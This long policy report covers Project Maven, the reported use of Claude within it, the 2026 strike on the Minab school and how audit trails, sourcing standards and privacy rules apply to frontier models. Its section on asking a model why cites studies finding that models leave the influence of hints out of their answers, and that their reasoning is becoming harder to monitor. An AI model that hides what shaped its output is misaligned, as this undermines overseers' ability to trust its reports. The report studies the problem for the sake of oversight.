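Project Maven started in 2017 with detectors for drone video and grew into a platform that staff use to plan strikes. It has included Claude, Anthropic's frontier model, since late 2024. The US military used the system in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

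No public evidence shows that Claude picked the school. Press accounts of the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry point to an old database entry that several people could have corrected, and to staff who expected software to make a check that it did not make.

### From drone video to a targeting platform

Maven's first detectors searched drone footage from the Middle East for places where militants might be hiding, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The military had more cameras than people to watch the video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, illustrates the scale with a 2022 remark by a satellite company's technology chief that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

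After finding a truck in a video, staff planning a strike have to work out whose it is, what else is nearby and which aircraft could reach it. They used to do this by moving information between eight or nine systems, sometimes on printouts. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said staff spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir built after Google left the project in 2018, puts all of this on one map. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs operations in the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to it in 2024. The detectors are now one of many feeds. A detector puts a yellow box around a possible target, and a person confirms or corrects the label. The user can then select the target and see a ranked list of aircraft and other weapons that could strike it, compared by time, distance and fuel. The user orders the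 strike and watches the result on the same screen.

The figure of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 comes from exercises that the 18th Airborne Corps held during this stage, in 2023 and 2024. Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it was bringing Claude to classified networks, so the saving came from the platform and its detectors. The figure does not describe staffing in the Iran campaign.

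### What Claude does inside Maven

Users reach Claude through another Palantir product, which connects language models to the platform. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that describe three tools. Maven Threads lets users ask questions about documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organisation's information and tools. Maven Logic lets staff build and test small functions that run on a language model, without writing code. A language model also helps staff search the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

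These documents are good evidence of what the product offers, but not of what Centcom's staff did with it. Sean Batir, Maven's former technology chief at NGA, told Manson that language models could find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent. Such an interpretation is much harder to check than a yellow box, and Batir's remarks don't show how often anyone asked for one.

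Press accounts of Claude's role contradict one another. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times reported that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. But The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers. A source close to Anthropic likewise told Channel 4 News, for *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*, that Claude had not drawn up target lists, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in that answer.

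The more modest description of Claude's role is probably closer to the truth. Maven proposes targets and contains Claude, so a reporter could easily credit Claude with the whole system's work. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* concluded that separate models detect objects in images and that Maven could presumably run without Claude, with more manual steps, though it acknowledged that its account of the system was partly speculative. Even a modest role could matter. If Claude summarises the file on a building and leaves out a note about a playground, it has influenced the decision without adding anything to a target list.

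### A thousand targets in a day

Just before the war began, the administration ordered agencies to phase out Claude after a contract dispute with Anthropic, but the military kept using it. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Centcom had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, and the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

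It is unclear how much of this speed came from the language model. The number of strikes also depends on how many missiles and aircraft are available. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that such models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but nobody has published the measurements behind those figures, and they come without an error rate. CSIS asserts that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it doesn't compare mistakes before and after.

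The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, which carries Washington Post reporting, describes huge target lists that American and Israeli planners had built beforehand. Staff therefore had not chosen 1,000 targets from scratch in one day. During the planning, Maven produced suggested targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance. Analysts added hundreds of locations in the last weeks. It is unclear whether the school was among them, and a former senior defence official expected that the site had been on a list for much longer.

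Officials, including Centcom commander Admiral Cooper, have consistently said that people make the final decision on every strike. The established procedure gives them several chances to stop one. Intelligence staff maintain a database of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. Specialists match weapons to targets, lawyers advise, and a commander, usually a three-star officer, gives approval. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), reviewers would also have rechecked each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

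All these people may have done their jobs and still approved the school, if each of them relied on the same database entry.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Satellite pictures show how the site changed, and press investigations have established some of what American staff knew.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
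| 2013 to 2016 | A wall and separate entrances cut the building off from the base |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | Satellite images show brightly painted walls and a football pitch |
| 2019 | A US analyst notices the changes and records them |
| 2022 | More walls separate a neighbouring clinic from the other buildings |
| Shortly before the war | Officials receive warnings that old targets need checking again |
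| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school during the first wave of strikes |

The official target database was out of date and still listed the school as part of the base. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence agency, maintains the database, and each entry has a number and an organisation responsible for keeping it current.

According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, the analyst entered the note in a digital tool that was not linked to the target database, so it never reached the people planning strikes. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

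The age of the imagery does not fully explain the error. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall, the entrances and the playground were visible from space. If that date is right, a reviewer could have recognised the school even in the old imagery. The label was older than the imagery, and reviewers who expected a naval building may have thought they saw one.

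Reported death tolls differ. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County announced a final total of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child, down from an earlier official figure of 168. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in air strikes, gives a range of 157 to 168, including at least 123 children. The Washington Post, citing Iranian state media, reported at least 175 deaths in March, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. The prosecutor's and Airwars' totals deserve more weight because both are based on lists of named victims.

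### What has come out of the inquiry

President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March, the New York Times reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that the United States was responsible and that Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated DIA data. Investigators had looked at whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Officials told the newspaper that the mistake was human error in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it.

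Later reports suggested that the mistake might have been avoided. In July, CNN's sources said senior officers had received messages warning that intelligence on targets in Iran was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*. Officers put the targets on the strike list anyway.

In *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, Turse (2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut the staff whose job was to prevent civilian deaths, scrapped a database of records, and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that senior commanders had unanimously opposed the cuts when Hegseth consulted them in 2025. By the time their article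 appeared, the department was considering restoring part of the programme.

Bloomberg published the fullest account in September, citing officials involved in the unpublished inquiry. Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises it, though the headline goes further than the findings. Investigators named flawed intelligence, outdated imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. Centcom's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist had reviewed the site. Staff had used Maven to do in minutes what used to take hours, and some had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for the school.

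Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that reviews the intelligence on a target again and looks for errors that people have missed. This shows that the check some staff were counting on was technically possible, but it doesn't prove the earlier version was defective, since software can work as designed and still lack a useful check.

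Also in September, a United Nations fact-finding mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had gone astray. This implies that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, but not that the officers knew it was a school. As Anzalone (2026) reported in *UN Report*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence", and the State Department dismissed its report as not credible, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

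The Pentagon does not appear to have published its own report. Egypt Independent reported that, according to members of Congress, a general from outside Centcom submitted a first version in April and Centcom has held it since. In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was nearly finished. Cooper accepted that the deaths "correlated with a US strike" but did not accept responsibility, and described the school as "an active IRGC base", referring to the Revolutionary Guard. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the elections of 3 November.

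### Was software to blame?

Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, blamed people. They said the base was a deliberate target that analysts had selected long before the war, while AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. They also said analysts missed changes in the pictures and failed to record public information about the school. This account explains the wrong coordinates well. The false label existed years before Claude was added to Maven, and planners using paper maps and the same database could have made the same mistake.

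It explains the failed review less well. Forecast International argued that the speed of targeting had overwhelmed the people meant to verify the data, and the Bloomberg findings support this. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objected to asking whether an AI system had mistaken a school for a base, because software can make existing failures worse without introducing new ones. An old entry does little harm when planners work through a database slowly, but it becomes much more dangerous when they can turn a thousand entries into strikes in a day.

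These two explanations are compatible, and together they account for nearly everything made public. But the pace was also a choice. If a fresh look at one target takes half an hour, checking 1,000 of them takes 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 analysts. The half-hour is a guess, and some sites would take far longer, but a government that had spent thousands of hours building the lists could probably have found the time. Officers had already been warned, according to CNN, that the work was needed.

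According to Bloomberg, some Centcom staff involved in the Minab case took the absence of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound, although Palantir says that finding such problems was never its responsibility. This overreliance also differs from the kind in the aircraft experiments, where people accepted a wrong answer from an adviser. Measuring the accuracy of Maven's outputs could not have revealed the staff's misunderstanding.

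The full report may still change this account. The public knows about the inquiry through unnamed officials, some of whom may be protecting a command, an agency or a supplier. In March, investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached the officers who set the coordinates, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The published accounts would look much the same whether or not someone had asked Claude to summarise the Minab file.

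### Rules that could have caught the error

The simplest protection would have been a rule on the age of data, based on the date of the newest image that someone had compared with the label. The date of the last review could have looked recent, because staff had reviewed the building several times. If planners had needed a comparison from the past year for every fixed target, the school could not have stayed on the list without someone seeing its playground in an image.

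Independent verification would probably have worked too. A source told The Intercept (2026) that staff normally corroborate a target with other intelligence and study it, and the civilians around it, as close to real time as possible. The military also has an optional formal process, target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Centcom carried out vetting.

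Such a check is independent only if the second person uses different evidence. Another officer who opened the same entry would have seen the same label. Searching the web might have turned up the school's website, with years of photographs of its pupils, or its entry in a local business listing, both of which Reuters found within two weeks of the strike.

Named accountability is the weakest of these protections, because it mostly works after the event. Retired Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Centcom, said that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", but no public account names the person who approved this target. It is also unclear who was responsible for the database entry. A person familiar with the process could tell the Washington Post only that it was probably either the DIA or Centcom's own intelligence staff. A named officer who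 had to certify that the entry was current might at least have responded to the warnings.

Rules written for AI also applied. The White House's 2024 framework was still in force on 28 February, and using Maven to propose and rank targets would very likely have counted as high-impact under it. The Pentagon should then have trained operators on how the system was likely to fail and taken steps against overreliance, unless its chief AI officer had waived those practices. Staff who expected Maven to catch old intelligence had either missed that training, forgotten it or received training that did not cover the point. The 2020 intelligence framework contains a simpler remedy, a written statement of what a system should not be used for. A line in it saying that Maven did not check the age of intelligence might have been enough.

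These rules apply whether the software is a detector, a map or a frontier model. They failed at Minab because people skipped them or treated them as optional, and a better definition of AI would not have helped.

### Would a language model have caught it?

Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since it can take in far more information than the analysts did and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. Targeting experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times similarly suggested that software could compare every target with a public service such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, and told the Washington Post that anyone who expects AI to "magically solve the fog and friction of war" is lying.

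Claude was already in Maven that day, but this doesn't count against the optimists, because there are no reports that anyone asked it to look for schools. Somebody has to instruct a frontier model to check a target list, give it access to current images and public listings, and decide what happens to its warnings.

The Pentagon could test this cheaply with old target lists. For example, a list of 1,000 sites might include ten that have since become schools, clinics or homes. If the model flagged nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other 990, reviewers would have about 59 warnings to investigate. At half an hour each, they would need roughly 30 hours to find nine potentially disastrous errors. The tenth site would be at greater risk than before if reviewers treated the lack of a warning as clearance, as some reportedly did with Maven.

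Minab cannot replace that test because it is a single strike, the language model may have played no part in it, and there is no reliable count of other mistakes to compare it with. One wrong target in 13,000 would be an error rate of less than 0.01 per cent, but that assumes there were no others. Cooper told Congress that Minab was the only one of 39 reported incidents that matched a US strike. Rose and Allam, however, wrote of hundreds of civilian deaths since the protection programme was cut.

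A fair comparison would also need a list of the strikes in which staff used Claude and what they used it for, but that list may not exist. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, a reprint from The Independent, reported during the first weeks of the war that the United States may not record its use of AI in individual air strikes. Airwars reported that when it and The Independent asked about an earlier strike, which killed a civilian named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in February 2024, a military spokesperson replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". If nobody kept a record, there might be no indication even if AI had been used.

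## Can audit trails show what a frontier model did and why?

An audit trail is a set of records that lets an inspector reconstruct who used a system, for what purpose, with which data and with what result. For the strike on Minab, it might show whether anyone opened the school's file in Maven, whether Claude summarised the file, and what the summary left out. No such record is public, and there may never have been one.

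Inspectors use audit trails to establish who did what, such as which officer approved a target and whether a model drafted the file, to reproduce a result by running the same model on the same material, and to explain why the model produced it. For a launcher detector, one short record helps with all three. For a frontier model, a good log can show who did what, but reproducing the result takes special engineering, and the model's own explanation is weak evidence.

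### Versions, audits and notice of changes

In its 2020 framework, the U.S. Intelligence Community asked whether an auditor could tell which model version was in use at any moment, and whether records would link each output to the model iteration and data behind it. Ben Huebner, then ODNI's civil liberties chief, told reporters that lawyers, inspectors general and privacy officers would use this documentation for oversight, according to C4ISRNET.

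Staff can identify a detector and its data with a version number and a list of training images. For a frontier model, "the data" could mean the reports that software placed in the prompt or the text used for training. A log can list the reports. But the company that trained the model may not disclose the training text, and even a complete list of it would not show which documents led to a particular sentence.

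ODNI made some of this compulsory in Directive 505. Intelligence organisations must periodically audit their AI for performance and compliance, but the directive doesn't specify how often. They must be able to trace data from input to output "to the maximum extent practicable", which gives them a lot of latitude when the output is an essay. They must also register every model, and the Intelligence Community's chief AI officer decides what a registry entry contains.

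The directive requires an organisation to give the chief AI officer at least 30 days' notice of an expected change, but only if the change could seriously harm another organisation's work or degrade an assigned intelligence function. A company's routine upgrade might improve most tasks but make translation from one rare language worse. Nobody would know that the upgrade required notice unless someone had tested that language. The organisation also can't give 30 days' notice of a change that the company hasn't told it about.

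Congress has put part of the audit rule into law. The U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to set policies on how agencies should audit models and what documents auditors should receive. The policies must also cover documentation for models that agencies buy, and how agencies track the other systems affected when they retrain or retire a model. As far as possible, the policies must apply to publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments, and many uses of frontier models fit that description. These duties still applied after the White House rescinded Memorandum 25, because a president can't rescind a statute.

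NSPM-11 does not mention audits or logs, though it defines controllability partly as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes. Directive 505 still appears in ODNI's official public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, which is modest further evidence that it remains in force for now. According to a notice above the list, all the Community's policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

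### Citing a model as a source

Intelligence analysts had to show their sources and reasoning long before they used chatbots. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Directive 203, 2015) requires them to be aware of their assumptions and reasoning, and to separate information from assumptions and judgments. When a major judgment changes, they must explain what new information or different reasoning led to the change.

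ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, also requires analysts to cite a source in an endnote whenever a specific judgment depends on it, with enough detail for a reader to find it. If the source is not in systematic storage, the organisation must keep a record of it for at least a year. One of the directive's examples is "a chat session transcript". The phrase fits a session with an AI assistant equally well, though it presumably referred to a chat between people when the directive was written in 2015.

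In December 2024, ODNI issued a more specific standard, ICS 206-01, for citing public, commercial and open-source information. Federal News Network reported that it covers both classification models and generative AI, and that it replaced a 2017 version that was not public. Such a standard was already needed, because the CIA's open-source branch had launched a chatbot for its analysts, as the Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) noted. According to a guide by Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source, so analysts must cite it in enough detail for readers to judge its contribution, including details such as the model version, prompt and settings.

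Audit trails are the clearest case of officials extending an old rule to fit frontier models, and most of the extension works. The field for accuracy is the difficult part. Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for open-source analysts, gives precision and recall as examples of what to record. A detector has these figures, but a general assistant doesn't until someone tests it on the particular task.

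The standard's title also limits it to public, commercial and open-source material. If a model summarises only secret reports, it is unclear whether the analyst has to cite the prompt. Under Directive 206, the analyst should cite the most original source, meaning the reports, so the endnotes might not mention the model. Readers would then have to rely on Directive 505's separate requirement to tell them when AI has substantially influenced what they receive. That requirement has exceptions for security and operations, and a notice that AI was involved doesn't show what the AI did.

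One year is also a short time to keep a transcript. At Minab, an analyst recorded the changes to the school in 2019, and the strike came in 2026. If an assistant had helped to write a target file in 2019, the sourcing rule alone would have let the agency delete the transcript years before anyone needed it. Other records laws may require longer retention. For estimates with a stated time horizon, Directive 206 extends the period to the length of that horizon, up to five years. The directive also covers only designated products that go outside the organisation, so a summary that an analyst sends to a colleague in the same organisation may need no record.

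In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, the Intelligence Community's open-source executive, called the standard "the first of several updates". ODNI's public list includes no separate standard for citing AI in work based on secret sources.

### One detector alert and one assistant session

Suppose an inspector wants to review both a detector's alert on a single satellite tile and the session in which an assistant read 400 reports and drafted the 20-page invasion assessment.

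| Field | Detector alert | Assistant session |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One frozen set of parameters, which the agency can archive | The company's name for the model and, if available, an exact build number |
| Standing instructions | None; the threshold is the nearest equivalent | The operator's text, which an administrator may edit at any time |
| Conversation | None; the input is one tile | Every prompt, pasted passage and reply, in order |
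| Retrieved documents | None | Each report, which edition it was, and which passages reached the model |
| Sampling settings | None | The settings that control how randomly the software picks words |
| Tool calls | None | Each search or piece of code, and what came back |
| Output | Boxes and scores | Every draft, and the model's written reasoning if the company provides it |
| Analyst's edits | Confirmed, rejected or relabelled | Changes to wording throughout 20 pages |

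The detector's record fits on a few lines, but the assistant's could run to hundreds of thousands of words. Even one missing field can make the rest misleading. Without the standing instructions, for example, an inspector might blame the model for ignoring Russian-language reports when an administrator had told it to use only English ones. A log of search terms isn't enough either, because the same search may return different reports a month later.

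The analyst's edits are probably the easiest field to lose, because the assistant's log doesn't record changes made after the analyst copies a draft into a word processor. If the final assessment contains a false sentence, the inspector can check whether it was in the last logged draft. If it wasn't, it could have come from the analyst, a supervisor or a second chatbot. If the analyst used a free public chatbot, the agency may have no log at all.

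### Why the same prompt can give a different answer

An inspector who has every field in the table may still get different text when rerunning the session. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and other software then picks one. That software should always pick the most probable token if a setting called temperature is zero, but at higher settings it chooses at random, favouring more probable tokens. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found low consistency when small models answered the same multiple-choice questions repeatedly, even though each answer was a single letter.

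The random draws come from a formula that starts with a number, the seed. If the log includes the seed, an inspector can repeat the draws. But *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed fixes only the draws. The probabilities can still change slightly from one run to the next, even at temperature zero.

One reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

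The order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the chip divides up its sums. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this as the main reason models give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. An analyst's assessment might therefore read differently because more colleagues were using the system.

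The effect is largest where the model is least certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it on several kinds of chip and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A choice between "likely" and "possible" could easily fall in that range. Once one word differs, the model continues from different text, and the differences can grow. If each of 1,000 tokens had a 0.1 per cent chance of changing, independently of the others, only about 37 per cent of reruns would match in full.

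Rounding also affects detectors, but a tiny change in a score matters only when the score is almost exactly at the threshold, and one alert doesn't affect the next tile.

Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the company got identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and that the baseline version of its method reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent. The paper also describes LLM-42, a method that enforces identical output only for the requests that need it, so the slowdown depends on the number of such requests. An agency could turn on such a method for assessments that inform serious decisions and leave it off for job descriptions.

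This works only if the agency can still run the old model. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that cloud providers may put a new version behind an unchanged model name. OpenAI supplies an identifier, the system fingerprint, that helps customers track such changes. It could show an inspector that something had changed since the original session, but it couldn't bring back the earlier model. To run that model, the agency would need its own copy or a contract that keeps old versions available. Either would depend on how much control the company gives up.

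*Stochastic CHAOS* also argues against making models deterministic at all, and for intelligence analysis the argument has some merit. Suppose the software runs the invasion question 20 times, and the model answers "likely" 12 times and "roughly even chance" 8 times. In Directive 203, those phrases mean different ranges, 55 to 80 per cent and 45 to 55 per cent. An analyst who saw only one answer, however reproducible, would not know how unstable it was. No one could explain the change between answers in the way the directive requires, either, because there was no new information. An agency can make each run reproducible and still see this variation by running important questions more than once.

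### Asking the model why

An inspector could reproduce a model's sentence and still not know why the model wrote it. The Intelligence Community recognised this problem in older models too, warning in 2020 that AI can get the expected result "despite using inappropriate criteria". For example, a launcher detector might respond to tyre tracks and fail when a launcher is parked on concrete. But analysts could manage without an explanation because they could check the image themselves.

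With a 20-page assessment, the reasons matter more. Huebner said in 2020 that an intelligence briefer could never tell a cabinet member "that's kind of what the algorithm is telling us". Anyone can ask a frontier model how it reached a conclusion and get a clear answer, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Both are just more output, though, and either may omit something that affected the conclusion.

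Researchers test whether a model's explanation shows why it gave an answer by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the model mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a large difference between what models write in their reasoning and what they tell the user.

| Model | Mentions the hint in its reasoning | Mentions the hint in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
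| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, and these three models showed the largest gaps. But the gaps are far too large for keyword errors to explain. An agency that logs only the answers would lose nearly all mentions of the hint, so it should also keep the written reasoning if it can get this from the company.

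The reasoning is not a complete record either. *Lie to Me* put the overall rate at which models acknowledged the hint's influence at 69.7 per cent with another language model as the judge, and at 82.6 per cent with a method based partly on text matching. The two methods disagreed most about hints that invited the model to agree with the user or to stay consistent. Models also acknowledged the influence of hints that applied social pressure less often than that of hints that involved breaking rules. This is a problem for intelligence work, where a prompt might easily begin "My division chief thinks they will invade".

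*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) had already challenged this sort of test. Its experiments gave models a hint that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and examined the cases in which the model switched to that answer. The paper argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so checking for a mention may make models look less faithful than they are. This is a fair criticism of the scores, because a person who reconsiders a question after hearing a professor's opinion may give genuine reasons for the new answer without mentioning the professor. But the paper tested only small and medium-sized models, and an inspector would still want to know that the professor's opinion had influenced the answer.

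The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A record of everything a model writes may therefore become less informative over time.

The prompt is better evidence than the model's explanation. If the log includes the sentence about the division chief, an inspector can see the pressure on the model even if the model never mentioned it.

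### Is the record of a human analyst any better?

Defenders of AI can reply that agencies have never had a full record of how people reach their conclusions. An inspector reviewing a human analyst's assessment usually has the finished text, its endnotes, some emails and whatever the analyst remembers. Under Directive 206, analysts should avoid "exhaustive source listings". People can also be wrong about their own reasons, and nobody records which passages they read closely.

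The reply is largely right about evidence of what happened. Suppose the invasion assessment left out three reports that pointed to a routine exercise. A complete session log would show whether the search missed them or the model received them but did not use them. The first fault calls for a better search, and the second for a different model or prompt. A human analyst asked about 400 reports from two years ago probably could not give an inspector that much detail.

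An inspector can also run experiments on a model that would be impossible with a person. Suppose the assessment relied on an intercepted order. The inspector could run the session 20 times with the order and 20 times without it. If the model answers "likely" 18 times with the order but only 6 times without it, the order influenced the answer, whatever the model wrote about its reasons. This experiment can miss an influence when two reports contain the same news, because removing either one might change nothing even though removing both would change the answer.

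A human analyst has other advantages as a witness. The analyst can describe a conversation that no system recorded, remember that a source seemed unreliable, and face consequences for lying. The agency needs the analyst's testimony as well as the log, because the analyst decided which of the model's sentences to keep.

### Storage, secrecy and reviewers' time

Storing text is cheap, though storing video would cost much more. If each of the 400 reports has 2,000 words, together they take up about 5 megabytes. Even if half a million people each ran a session of that size every day, the logs would take up roughly 900 terabytes a year, which a large department can afford to store. Most sessions would be far smaller, and the software could store each report once and log only its number.

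Secrecy is harder to manage. A log of an agency's questions reveals what the agency doesn't know, which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Logs also combine material that agencies normally keep apart, so if a session draws on several secret programmes, few inspectors may have clearance to read its log. Logs can also contain information about Americans, which has its own rules on access and deletion. And analysts who know that a supervisor may read every prompt may be reluctant to explore unpopular theories, which is part of their job. Allowing only inspectors with a stated reason to read the logs would help reduce that reluctance.

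The largest cost is reviewers' time. If half a million people each held one session a day and a review took five minutes, the department would need about 5,200 full-time reviewers to check every session. Reviewing one session in a thousand would take only about five. But if one session in 10,000 involved serious misuse, about 50 cases would occur each day, and the five reviewers would see about one every 20 working days. Random review can measure how common ordinary mistakes are, but it will miss nearly all cases of rare, serious misuse. Software can pick out suspicious sessions for people to read, though setting it to miss fewer cases usually produces more false alarms.

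Logs are much more useful when an inspector starts from a known decision and works backwards. To do that, the inspector needs a link from the decision to the session, such as a session number in an endnote or a target file. Adding one would take seconds, but neither Directive 206 nor Directive 505 specifically requires it. Without a link, even a perfect log could be of as little use as the analyst's note about the Minab school, which stayed for years in a tool that the target database could not read.

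## Do rules on personal and classified data fit a trained model?

American rules on personal and classified information assume that sensitive data is held in records, such as session logs. An official can find a record, decide who may read it and delete it when the law requires. A trained model does not hold its training text as separate records. If that text included a report giving an American's address, the model may repeat the address even though it contains no file that anyone could delete.

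### Rules written for records

The main rules on personal information come from Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981. An intelligence agency may collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that its head establishes and the Attorney General approves. US persons are American citizens, permanent residents, and certain American companies and associations. Each agency has its own procedures, known as the Attorney General's guidelines.

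*The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's version works. Suppose a military intelligence agency intercepts a foreign official's email that names an American shipping agent. The email counts as collected when one of the agency's components receives it. The agency may keep it for up to five years without evaluating it. An analyst who wants to search unevaluated material for the shipping agent's name needs a reason connected to the mission, must keep the search narrow and must write down the justification. The agency may generally share the name only with trained people who need it. If nobody finds grounds to keep the email, the agency deletes it.

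When data is collected matters most, because the other duties start then. Under the Pentagon's older definition, published by The Intercept (2014), an employee had to receive the information for official use and take a step that showed an intent to use or keep it. The Department of Defense (2016) listed a new definition among the main changes in its revised manual. Receiving the information is now generally enough, though data that an employee sees but neither saves nor uses still doesn't count as collected.

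Analytic machine learning seldom made these rules hard to apply. Software that transcribes a phone call produces a transcript alongside the recording, and the agency can delete both. The NSA trained its courier detector on phone records, but the detector returned only a score, so an analyst could not use it to retrieve someone's call records.

### What stays in the parameters

Training on a document changes a model's parameters slightly but leaves no copy of the document in the model. Still, as Feldman acknowledges, models sometimes reproduce passages from their training text. They do this most often with passages that appeared many times or contained unusual patterns.

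A model can reliably predict a passport number only if its parameters have in effect stored the digits, because only one sequence is correct. The words "the meeting will take place on" can continue in many ways, so the model learns a general pattern instead. A passport number that appears once in the training text may leave little trace, but one that appears 500 times pushes the parameters towards the same digits 500 times.

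Intelligence files probably contain a lot of text like this. Offices forward the same report to one another and quote it in later reports, and they identify people by phone numbers and dates of birth. The research Feldman cites mostly concerns other kinds of text, and no agency appears to have published a measurement for a model trained on intelligence files.

Feldman argues that known safeguards make the risk increasingly manageable. One of them, differential privacy, adds random noise during training. In its strictest form, it guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where engineers choose ε. If each report is one record and ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so one report can hardly affect what the model reveals. But the guarantee is weaker for someone who appears in many records. For an American named in 20 reports,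 the limit rises to *e*², or about 7.4. Engineers can set the guarantee for each person instead of each record, but they would have to know which reports concern the same person.

Another safeguard is software that blocks personal details in a model's answers. Feldman cites a study in which one technique for protecting personal details cut leaks to 0 per cent while keeping more than 99 per cent of the model's usefulness. That result covers only the tests the researchers ran. A filter that recognises names and numbers might miss "the only American dentist in the port", which identifies someone just as well.

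An agency could measure the risk for its own model. Before training, testers would plant 300 invented passport numbers in the reports, repeating them about as often as real ones, then try to extract them from the trained model. If they recovered none, the true recovery rate for those methods would probably be below 1 per cent. If the reports held 20,000 real numbers, up to 200 could still leak, and a better extraction method might find more.

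### The interim guidance, from purchase to output

In late 2024, lawyers from several agencies set out how the old rules apply to foundation models (*Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance*, reproduced by AGORA, 2024). They acknowledged that these models "differ substantially" from the technologies officials had in mind when writing the executive order and guidelines.

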